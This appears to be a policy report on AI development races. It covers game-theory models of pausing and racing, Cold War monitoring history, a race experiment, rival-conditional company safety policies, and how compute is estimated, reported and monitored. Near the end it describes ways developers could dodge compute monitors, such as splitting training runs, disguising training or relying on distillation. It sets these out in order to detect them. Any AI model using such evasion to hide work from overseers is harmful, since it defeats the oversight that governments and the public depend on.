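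When a rival's actions become visible after a mean lag of 4, keeping to the agreed date is slightly better than waiting for proof, so an agreement can hold. Racing for ever is also an equilibrium, because stopping first isn't worthwhile. At a mean lag of 2, waiting for proof is better, so the agreement fails. Stopping first still isn't worthwhile, so every equilibrium is an endless race. At a mean lag of 0.5, firms see each other's actions soon enough to make stopping first worthwhile, and the chance that two rational firms both race for ever is at most 25%. At a mean lag of 0.1, that chance is at most 8%.

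A monitor that cut the lag from 4 to 2 would therefore do harm here, while one that cut it to 0.5 would help. More trust could also preserve the agreement. At a mean lag of 2, keeping to the date becomes the better choice if trust rises from 60% to 65%.

With these numbers, this danger arises only when trust is between about 57% and 70%. Above that range, faster monitoring never eliminates every way of stopping. In the paper's own example, where the hazard is 1 and r is 0.1, the range drops to about 7% to 12%, because racing is so likely to be fatal that even a small chance of a response is worth gambling on. The result is a reason not to assume that every improvement in monitoring helps, but it's too sensitive to the numbers to justify keeping a monitor slow.

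### When firms can slow down and resume

Developers that talk of pacing AI usually mean slowing down temporarily, which the model of permanent stops can't represent. If firms could restart, the model's ceiling would no longer hold, because the threat to resume could keep a race going past it. The same threat could also support an earlier stop. Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* studies the case in which firms can restart.

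Each of the two firms now chooses any speed from 0 to 1 and can change it at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the leading technology is at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms face a hazard, which continues during a pause until safety research catches up. Pacing means advancing at speed g.

In the simplest version, the hazard is a constant h whenever technology is ahead of safety. What happens depends on two cutoffs:

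- If h is below (1 − g)(a − b), the firms can't keep up permanent pacing. Racing together adds more to their income than the risk takes away.
- If h lies between (1 − g)(a − b) and (1 − g)a, racing and pacing are both equilibria. Each firm would pace with a rival that also paces, but would race against one that always races.
- If h is above (1 − g)a, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing isn't. Even a firm facing a rival that always races would gain by slowing down for a while.

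With a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Speeding up safety research to g = 0.8 lowers them to 0.2 and 0.4. At a hazard of 0.45, this would move the firms from the first case to the last without any change in monitoring.

Expectations matter most in the middle case. In one of the paper's examples, a firm with a small lead can race now or wait for its rival to catch up and then race. Against a rival that never slows down, waiting is worth 0.340 and racing 0.345. Waiting would be better than racing if the rival also slowed down once it caught up. A single developer's slowdown may therefore achieve little unless others already have reason to expect a response.

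Rivals also have to see a temporary slowdown while it lasts. If a monitor publishes a report one month after each quarter ends, news of an event takes two and a half months on average to come out. Many rivals would learn of a six-week delay like Anthropic's only after it had ended.

### Capability that stays inside the company

A developer can train a strong model and use it internally for months before releasing it. Fudenberg and Koh represent this with a fixed lag L between internal progress and release. In their model, rivals see only released capability, and only released capability earns money or creates risk.

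A firm that secretly switches from pacing to racing gains 1 − g of extra capability per unit of time. If its rival can respond only after a lag of L, the firm has a lead of (1 − g)L by then. The rival then races too, but at the same top speed, so it never closes the gap. A longer lag therefore makes cheating more attractive.

With a constant hazard, the comparison can be worked out by hand. Cheating is worth

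1/x − (1/x − 1/y) × exp(−xL),

where x = r − a + bg + h and y = r − a + b + h. Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(a − b)). The longest lag at which pacing survives is the one that makes these equal. For r = 3, a = 2, b = 1 and g = 0.5, it depends on the hazard as follows.

| Hazard | Longest lag that sustains pacing | How much the hidden lead raises a cheat's income |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.6 | 0.09 | 9% |
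| 0.75 | 0.27 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 84% |
| 1 or more | any | no limit |

The last column doesn't depend on the unit of time. At a hazard of 0.6, pacing breaks down if secrecy lets a cheater build a lead that raises its income by more than 9%. At 0.9, pacing can withstand a much larger hidden lead. As in the model of permanent stops, cheating must become visible sooner when the danger is moderate than when it is severe. If the hazard is below 0.5, even immediate disclosure isn't enough to sustain pacing.

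Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who work within a company and follow its internal research could shorten or remove this lag. Amodei has offered this kind of access. However, it shortens the lag only if rivals receive at least a summary of what the evaluators find. Evaluators who report only to the company may make its models safer without reassuring anyone else.

A compute monitor can shorten part of the lag without access to any model. Suppose training takes three months and testing takes another three. Rivals that wait for the release learn of the project six months after it began. A monitor that recognised the training run within two weeks could tell them more than five months sooner. It would miss progress from better algorithms on the same chips, so the lag for that progress would not shrink.

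This analysis is weakest in assuming that only released systems create risk, as the Hugging Face attack showed. If internal systems are dangerous too, a hidden race puts both firms at risk before the rival or the public knows. The deadline for a warning may then be much shorter than the lag that keeps firms honest. It depends on breakout time, which is how long an actor needs to reach a dangerous capability after it starts to depart from what it declared.

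### More rivals, weaker signals and unknown danger

When there are more than two developers, a firm that stops first has to wait for its slowest rival to notice. If four rivals each learn of the stop independently, the last one takes, on average, about 2.1 times as long as the mean lag for a single rival (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4). All four must also be willing to respond. If each is 90% likely to respond, independently of the others, the chance that all four will is 66%.

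*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives another reason to expect trouble when there are more labs. In its model, each lab counts only its own share of the damage that its speed might do, so adding labs makes each one more willing to hurry. In the main scenario, three competing labs take 18 months to get through a stage of development that would take 69 months under a rule binding all of them. If only one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others slow only part of the way. The scenario's inputs are illustrative. Each lab also chooses only once how much of its compute to spend on research, so the model doesn't test how labs respond to news.

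In the same model, if every lab published its findings on capability immediately, the labs would slow to the pace of the common rule, because none of them could get ahead. A compute monitor wouldn't have this effect, since it reveals how many chips a lab is using but not what the lab has discovered.

In both papers by Fudenberg and Koh, what a firm learns about its rival is always true. Real monitors will sometimes mistake a maintenance shutdown for a pause, or an ordinary job for a secret training run. The formulas for trust give a rough idea of how reliable a report of a stop must be. Take r = 0.3, h = 0.6, a = 0.5 and b = 0.25 again, and suppose that a false report means the rival will never stop. If firmer evidence would take 2 time units on average, a firm should stop on the first report only if that report is at least 64% likely to be true. If firmer evidence would take just half a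 unit, the threshold rises to 83%, because the firm loses little by waiting.

A false accusation of cheating could do even more damage. In Fudenberg and Koh's second model, one way to sustain pacing is the threat that both firms will race forever after any departure. With perfect information, the threat is enough and neither firm has to carry it out. But a monitor that checked once a month and raised a false alarm in 1% of checks would have a 45% chance of raising at least one within five years. Under that rule, a single false alarm would end the agreement. A workable agreement would need time to check alarms and a milder response than permanent racing, both of which add to the delay before a real cheat faces consequences.

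Both papers also assume that the firms know how dangerous the technology is and agree about it. In the first example, the hazard starts at 0.1 and the ceiling is at 8. A firm that thinks the hazard starts at 0.05 would put its ceiling at 11.5 and continue to that point even after seeing its rival stop at 8. If the more cautious firm is right, those extra 3.5 units of time carry a 92% chance of disaster. A rival that expects this has less reason to stop. Monitoring compute would not settle such a disagreement, although shared evidence about the danger might.

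In *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022), Stafford, Trager and Dafoe assume that knowledge of the technology grows over time. Players who wait may understand it better and so use it more safely. A visible pause can therefore do more than postpone the risk, provided that developers use the time to learn.

Finally, the ceiling in *Racing to Ruin* applies only if the danger ends when development does. A dangerous model may remain dangerous for as long as it exists. Fudenberg and Koh find that if the risk persists, a firm stops only when its gain a is no greater than the hazard's growth rate divided by r + h. In the first example, a is 0.5 and that ratio never exceeds 0.2, so the ceiling disappears and both firms race for ever, even if each can see everything the other does. A firm that already faces a severe risk has little future income to protect, so a further increase in the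 risk does less to deter it.

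## What past arms races, an experiment and company rules show

In the models, competitors who learn the truth about a rival act on it. In practice, a government or company has to change its mind and then its plans. Twice in the twentieth century, the United States kept building weapons after discovering that it had badly overestimated a rival's weapons programme.

### The missile gap, 1957–61

After the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that the Soviets would soon have far more intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) than the United States. In a National Intelligence Estimate of August 1958, US agencies judged that the Soviets could have 100 ICBMs in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. The agencies based these figures mostly on what Soviet factories could produce, because they had seen very little of the actual production. American U-2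 spy planes photographed only part of the country, and their flights over it ended when the Soviets shot one down in May 1960.

Corona, the first American photographic satellite, returned its first pictures in August 1960. In June 1961, US intelligence agencies still estimated that the Soviet Union had 50 to 100 ICBM launchers. By September, after studying more pictures, they had cut the estimate to between 10 and 25. Even that was too high, since later evidence points to four operational launch pads at Plesetsk in northern Russia and perhaps two more at the test range.

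The satellites had corrected the error, but US building didn't slow. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, and a month later President Kennedy asked Congress for money to speed up the Polaris and Minuteman programmes. By 1967 the United States had 1,054 ICBMs and 656 missiles on submarines. The force might have been larger without the satellites, because the Air Force wanted many more Minuteman missiles than it got.

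In a speech in San Francisco in September 1967, McNamara said that the United States had more warheads than it needed and would have built fewer if it had known more about Soviet plans. In 1961, American planners could use satellites to count the Soviet missiles already in place, but they were ordering weapons for the middle of the decade and had to guess what the Soviets would have by then. A compute monitor would leave the same gap if it counted installed chips but not chip orders and construction sites.

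The correction also affected the Soviets. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, announced publicly that the United States was well ahead, which ended years of Soviet bluffing. A year later, Soviet missiles were in Cuba. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to make up for his weakness in ICBMs and how much he wanted to protect Cuba. If the first motive mattered, the side that was behind took a gamble after its rival exposed its weakness.

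### The Manhattan Project after the German threat had gone

The United States began its atomic bomb project largely because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. In November 1944, Allied troops captured Strasbourg, and an American intelligence team called Alsos found the papers of Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a leading German nuclear physicist. Samuel Goudsmit, the team's chief scientist, concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and wasn't close to building one. The German army had given up in 1942 on building one before the war ended.

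In his memoir *Alsos* (1947), Goudsmit recalls telling an officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted more proof and kept Alsos searching until the spring of 1945, when it found a small, unfinished reactor in a cave at Haigerloch. Work on the American bomb continued throughout. Germany surrendered in May, and the United States first tested its bomb in July.

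Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left at the end of 1944 after he heard that the Germans had abandoned their bomb project. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that many of his colleagues stayed because they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, while some hoped it would save American lives in the war against Japan and others worried about their careers. Because of secrecy, most of the workforce also never heard that the Germans had stopped.

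By then the project had other purposes. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944 that the bomb might be used against Japan, and Rotblat recalled Groves saying earlier that year that the project's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Disproving the fear that started a race may therefore change little if the participants have since found other reasons to continue. An AI company that first hurried because of a rival may now also have investors to satisfy. Before building a monitor, its designer could ask each participant what it would do differently if it learned that its rivals were far behind.

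### The 1972 agreements

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed two agreements that depended on monitoring. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two missile-defence sites with up to 100 interceptors each. The Interim Agreement froze land-based long-range missile launchers for five years, at 1,054 for the United States and about 1,600 for the Soviet Union, and set separate limits for submarines. Each side used its own "national technical means", chiefly satellites, to check the other's compliance. Both promised not to interfere with this monitoring or deliberately hide anything from it.

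They also set up a commission where either side could ask about suspicious activity. In 1973 the United States noticed new silos that looked like extra missile launchers. The Soviets answered that they were building protected launch-control posts, and the Americans accepted this after watching the sites for several more years. The Soviets complained about shelters that covered American silos during construction work, and the United States made the shelters smaller. Without the commission, either country could have treated an ambiguous picture as proof of cheating.

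Launcher numbers stayed roughly where the agreement put them, but both countries added thousands of warheads during the 1970s. Each new Minuteman III missile, for example, carried three warheads that could strike separate targets. Satellites could count silos but not the warheads inside a missile, so the negotiators had limited what they could verify, and the two countries competed on warheads instead. The launcher limits were also close to what both countries already planned, so the freeze is weak evidence that either gave much up.

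Missile defence is a better example of restraint. Both countries gave up nationwide defences, and in 1974 they cut the limit to one site each. The United States closed its only site in 1976, although cost and doubts about whether the system would work also contributed to that decision. Satellites made this restraint safer to agree to, though they didn't create it. In 1983 they revealed a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty didn't allow one. The dispute over what the radar meant lasted much longer, until the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989.

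Data centres resemble silos, and the work done inside them resembles the warheads. A limit on large sites could push developers to improve their algorithms or to use their permitted chips more dangerously. AI companies would also usually have to trust someone else's account of a rival's chips, whereas each superpower could rely on its own satellites.

### An experiment with a visible rival

It's hard to say what governments would have done with different information, but an experiment can vary the conditions of a race. Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han ran such an experiment online and described it in July 2026 in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. The 338 participants played in pairs, with each player acting as a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or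 unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The average race lasted nine rounds.

The player who got furthest won 100 points, and players who tied split them. But a winner or tied player who had taken unsafe steps could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The maximum chance of a setback was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player's own chance was that maximum multiplied by the share of their rounds that were unsafe.

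The payoffs show why one unsafe step was tempting. In the 90% group, two players who stayed safe for nine rounds would each earn 59 points, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the shared prize. A player who took just one unsafe step against such a rival would win the whole prize and expect about 99 points, allowing for a 10% chance of a setback. If the rival saw the step in time and also took one, they would tie again and each expect only 54 points, 5 fewer than if both had stayed safe.

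Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses before the experiment, and the data supported neither. Players were about as likely to choose unsafe development when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%. Their attitudes to risk, measured in a separate task beforehand, didn't predict their choices either.

The clearest other pattern, across 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards, was that players made more unsafe choices after their rival had made one. In the fullest statistical model, a rival's unsafe choice made the odds of an unsafe choice about 1.8 times as high (coefficient 0.607, p = 0.002) for players who were level with their rival and had just played safe. If such a player had a 50% chance of choosing unsafe development after a safe choice by the rival, the chance after an unsafe one would be about 65%.

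The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was further ahead was less likely to choose unsafe development. But this result is statistically significant only if the analysis adjusts for each player's first-round choice (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 without the adjustment). Among players who had just made an unsafe choice while their rival played safe, by contrast, being further ahead went with slightly more unsafe choices.

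The researchers found all of these patterns through exploratory analysis, after their original predictions had failed. That makes the patterns more likely to be due to chance, and a new experiment would have to confirm them. The researchers also warn against reading them as cause and effect, because each choice depends on everything both players have done so far.

The experiment also cannot show that disclosure makes a race safer, because every player could always see the rival's last choice, earnings, accumulated risk and progress. Only the maximum risk differed between groups. If players copy what they see, visibility could spread caution or recklessness, depending on who moves first. A direct test would hide the rival's choices from some pairs and show them to others two rounds late. Misreporting some choices would also help, since a player who copies a falsely reported unsafe step then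 takes a real one.

A setback in the game hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas a disaster caused by one AI developer could also hurt its rivals and the public. Players might be more careful if their choices endangered others, or less careful if they bore only part of the harm.

### Company rules that depend on rivals

AI companies have begun to state in advance how they will respond to their competitors. The February 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced an unconditional rule with conditional ones. According to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the protections needed at each level of capability and included a commitment to pause. Anthropic now argues that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the world may end up less safe.

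Three of the new commitments depend on competitors. The most demanding ones concern "highly capable" models, which in practice means models that could bring about in one year the AI progress that would take two years at the 2018–2024 rate.

- If Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed, but only while it believes it has a significant lead.
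- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make strong safety arguments, it will match or exceed their protections and delay until it can.
- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets safeguards for models that reach "High" or "Critical" levels of dangerous capability, but lets OpenAI lower them if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

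The same news can therefore affect the two companies differently.

| News about rivals | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| No rival is close to a highly capable model | Tightens: delay until the safety argument is strong | No stated effect |
| A rival is catching up | Loosens: the duty to delay ends with the lead | No stated effect unless the rival lacks comparable safeguards |
| All close rivals have strong protections | Tightens: match them, and delay if necessary | No specific duty to match |
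| One close rival has weak protections | Loosens: the duty to match all close rivals no longer applies | May loosen, under the conditions above |
| A rival finds a better, affordable safeguard | Tightens somewhat: make an effort to match it | No stated effect |

OpenAI's rules could also tighten indirectly. The group that reviews its safeguards considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including public evidence of how well those companies protect them. If rivals' protections turn out to be good, it is harder to argue that a poorly protected OpenAI model would add little danger.

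The standards of proof matter as much as the commitments. Anthropic has a duty to delay only if it has clear evidence that it is alone in front, and the duty ends as soon as it no longer believes its lead is significant, so a doubtful report that a rival has secretly gathered 100,000 chips could end it. OpenAI's exception requires rigorous confirmation, so the same report shouldn't be enough for it to lower its safeguards. To support Anthropic's commitment, a monitor would have to show reliably that nobody else is close, which requires wide coverage of undeclared compute.

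Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to know which of its scenarios applies and will have to use its judgement. A compute monitor could help by showing which developers have enough chips to train a highly capable model soon, but it couldn't show whether their safety arguments are good. Both companies' rules depend partly on the quality of those arguments.

In the models, some of the greatest dangers arise in a close race against a careless rival. Neither of Anthropic's commitments to delay applies in that case, because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead and not all of its competitors are careful. Still, if the overall risk from AI is high and Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to it, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Anthropic must also compare its capabilities and protections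 with those of its rivals in the report.

OpenAI's framework does require a delay in such a race if its safeguards aren't ready. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, and at the Critical level it must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. These rules still apply when a rival is careless, although the exception may let OpenAI meet them with weaker safeguards.

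The exception requires a company to keep its protections above its competitor's level, but a mistake could still lead both companies to lower theirs. Suppose two companies follow this rule and protect their models at level 10. If one wrongly concludes that the other has dropped to 4, it may lower its own protections to 5. The other can then correctly confirm that drop and lower its protections to 6. Each has stayed above the level it believed the other was at, but both are less protected than before. OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not rise meaningfully might prevent this, but OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met.

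Both documents may change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. In August, OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to revise its framework. It was still applying the framework in September, when it announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

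The companies' recent slowdowns didn't depend on these clauses. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks that summer because of the Hugging Face attack and early evidence about Astra's abilities, both of which concerned its own systems. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it to, and in November it delayed its next model by at least six weeks. According to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that six weeks was significant given the fierce competition, and he may extend the delay if progress by January is unsatisfactory. A competitor that read only the written commitments would have underestimated Anthropic's willingness to slow down.

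## Measuring declared compute and reading capability from it

Some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards depend on how capable their rivals are. A monitor that sees only a rival's declared chips has to infer capability from them. It can easily calculate how many FLOP the chips could have performed, but judging what a model trained with that much compute can do is difficult.

### From chips to FLOP

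To find the size of a training run, multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each chip, the share of that speed that goes into useful work (the utilisation) and the length of the run in seconds. If 100,000 chips can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second and run at 40% utilisation for 90 days, the total is

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

An inspector can count the chips and check their type, but outsiders usually have to guess utilisation and duration, which depend on how the owner used the chips. The same 100,000 chips give the following totals, in units of 10^26 FLOP.

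| Utilisation | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 2.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| 55% | 2.9 | 4.3 | 5.7 |

The largest total is more than four times the smallest. A monitor that doesn't know the utilisation can only calculate an upper limit. At 100% utilisation, which no real run reaches, the chips would perform 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. The monitor could therefore confirm that the owner stayed below 10^27 FLOP in that time, but not that it stayed below 3 × 10^26. The peak speed must also be defined, because many AI chips work about twice as fast when they store each number in half as many bits.

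A developer's description of its model allows a second estimate. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) uses the common rule that training takes about 6 FLOP for each of the model's parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. A model with a trillion parameters and 52 trillion tokens would need 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which matches the estimate from the chips. If the developer declared only 26 trillion tokens, its description would account for only half of the FLOP estimated from the chips. The chips may have run at 20% utilisation, the developer may have had to repeat part of the run, or the chips may have done another job that the developer left out.

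Two honest developers can report different compute figures for the same model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, explains that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most estimates cover only the final pretraining run, but the EU's AI Act also counts later fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data (training data generated by an AI). A developer that uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 3 × 10^24 for synthetic data would therefore pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 by the EU's count but not by the usual one.

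### Why equal compute can produce unequal models

Better algorithms let developers train equally good models with less compute. Seferis and Fist cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites an estimate that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling compute every nine months, or multiplying it by about 2.5 each year. At these rates, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in two to two and a half years. Both estimates rest on research from 2024 or earlier, so the current rate may differ.

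Chips also get cheaper. In 2020, training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing, and two years later Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) argues that such improvements spread existing capabilities to smaller developers while helping the biggest spenders reach new ones first. The largest declared clusters are therefore a sensible place to look for new dangers, but a fixed threshold will miss many of the developers who reproduce a dangerous capability later. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, likewise expects the cost of copying a capability to fall once someone has demonstrated it.

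Some specialised models never come near a compute threshold. Pilz and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took only about 10^20 FLOP to train. They think similar biological tools could help someone develop a weapon.

Their basic model assumes that every developer has access to the same improvements. If one company keeps its methods secret, chip counts can mislead even about who is ahead. At the rate of algorithmic progress Seferis and Fist cite, a company with 100,000 chips and a one-year lead in algorithms could train as good a model as a rival with 300,000.

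Developers also spend more compute after pretraining than they used to, particularly on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. In September 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about six months earlier. Epoch reasoned that OpenAI could get more for its money by training a smaller model heavily after pretraining. A monitor that ranked the two models by training compute would probably have placed GPT-5 below GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5 was generally stronger. Epoch expected OpenAI to return to larger runs once it had more chips.

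A finished model can also do better if it spends more compute on each answer. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a widely used model's total inference compute can exceed its training compute by several orders of magnitude. After training a trillion-parameter model, the 100,000 chips from the first calculation could run it. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so at 10% utilisation the chips could produce 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 AI agents working at 50 tokens a second each. If those agents did AI research, the developer's progress could speed up without any new training run to declare.

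A developer can also use distillation, which means training its model on the answers of a stronger one. The developer then benefits from another company's compute, which doesn't appear in its own total. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, describes this as part of a Chinese effort to overcome a shortage of chips. Anthropic also claims that distillation has helped Chinese developers stay close to the frontier, but it competes with them and wants stricter controls on them, so its account needs independent support. If Anthropic is right, a count of Chinese chips would make the American lead look larger than it is.

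Finally, a company's chips rarely all work on one model. Suppose 60,000 of the 100,000 serve customers, 25,000 run experiments and 15,000 train the next model. The 90-day run then uses 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP, rather than the 3.1 × 10^26 that all 100,000 would supply. Epoch estimated in 2025 that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work rather than to the final training runs of models it released. A monitor therefore needs to know how a company divides its chips as well as how many it has.

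The FLOP figure is still useful despite these problems, because it is easy to calculate and a developer can estimate it before training starts. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recommends using it as a filter to decide which models deserve a closer look. The figure is much weaker evidence for the claim in Anthropic's policy that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, because capability also depends on algorithms and later training.

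### What the law makes developers declare

The EU's AI Act imposes the clearest legal duty to report training compute. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", meaning it could cause large-scale harm. The current text of *Article 52*, published by the European Commission, requires the developer to notify the Commission within two weeks after a model meets that condition or the developer learns that it will. The notice must include the information needed to show that the model qualifies, though the developer may argue that the model is safe enough to be exempt. The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk if nobody has reported it.

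The timing of the notice depends heavily on when the two weeks begin. The 100,000 chips in the first calculation pass 10^25 FLOP on the third day. If the developer waited until two weeks after that, its notice would arrive on about day 17, when the run had already used 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP. But Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, a law firm's copy of the Act's explanatory text, points out that developers allocate compute well in advance. A developer that decides on such a run two months ahead should therefore give notice about six weeks before the run begins. Outsiders would struggle to prove when the developer decided.

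However, the developer gives this notice only once, rather than reporting compute continuously. The developer's technical documentation must also state the compute and time used for training, and the Commission can ask to see it. The public gets only a list of models with systemic risk, from which the Commission may leave out trade secrets. A rival can learn from the list that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, but not whether it used twice or fifty times that amount. The European Commission's guidance page *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the threshold as under review.

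Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). It sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of questions about safety, security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of released models, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and summaries of training data. The article doesn't list compute among the subjects. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* adds that the EU's AI Office has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal a run that a developer failed to report. The office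 may struggle to follow up many leads, because its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

The United States briefly had a plan that would have given a monitor more information. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP to the federal government, along with how they protected the resulting models and how those models did in safety tests. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report each cluster's location and computing power. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed collecting such reports every quarter. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalized the proposal.

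No federal law has replaced it. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 that would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Until Congress passes such a law, the binding rules come from the states.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP to decide which developers they cover, and their main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million, which must publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. In California, these companies must also send the state a summary of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. California can fine a company up to $1 million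 per violation, and New York up to $3 million for repeated violations. Neither law requires developers to report how many chips they have or when they start a training run.

### What outside evaluators could add

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators, who could provide much better information than any of these laws. An evaluator with the same access as employees could compare the company's declarations with its records of which jobs ran on which chips. The evaluator could also see how much compute went to customers, experiments and training, and how much of the progress came from better algorithms.

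However, access for evaluators doesn't by itself give anyone else a compute figure. The companies made these promises voluntarily, and no law punishes a company that withdraws its promise or hides part of its work. If the evaluators' job is to judge safety, they may never count the chips. A designer should therefore ask for specific statements that evaluators can check and others can use, such as "no training job above 10^25 FLOP ran at this company in December".

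| Source | Compute information | How often | Who receives it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice that a model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP; training compute in the technical documentation | Once per model; documentation on request | European Commission; the public sees a list of models | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| US order of 2023 (revoked) | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP; location and power of large clusters | Quarterly, under the proposed rule | US government | None now |
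| California and New York laws | None beyond the threshold for coverage | Safety reports at intervals and after incidents | State authorities and the public | Up to $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million in New York |
| Cloud companies' records | Chips rented, hours, network traffic and energy | Continuous | The cloud company | No federal penalty for keeping them private |
| Embedded evaluators | Potentially everything that employees can see | Continuous | The evaluators, and others only by agreement | None in law |

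### What cloud companies know about their customers

Cloud companies keep detailed records of the chips they rent out. A customer has to state how many chips it wants, which type and for how long. The company usually also measures energy use and the data that flows between machines and in and out of the site. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that these records already cover the main indicators a monitor needs.

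Governments mostly don't receive them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says Biden's order imposed identity checks on foreign customers, but the Commerce Department only proposed a rule for these checks, in January 2024, and never finished it. CNAS (2026) wrote in June that American cloud companies had no binding obligation to verify their customers or share that information with the government. This may change, as Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, expects the United States to need some limit on cloud access if it keeps trying to hold back Chinese AI, and a bill on remote access to chips could lead to compulsory customer checks with penalties.

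A customer might try to avoid notice by dividing one large training run into smaller jobs, run one after another or side by side, as money launderers divide a large deposit to stay below a bank's reporting limit. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring" and argue that cloud companies could probably detect it. The customer might also disguise training as some other kind of work.

Seferis and Fist's method begins by checking each job's total FLOP, its speed in FLOP per second and the rate at which its machines exchange data against a limit for each. A job that exceeds all three limits counts as training, and a job that exceeds any one of them counts as possible training. The limit on total FLOP has to be well below the legal threshold so that pieces of a larger run still count. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, they suggest a limit of 10^24.

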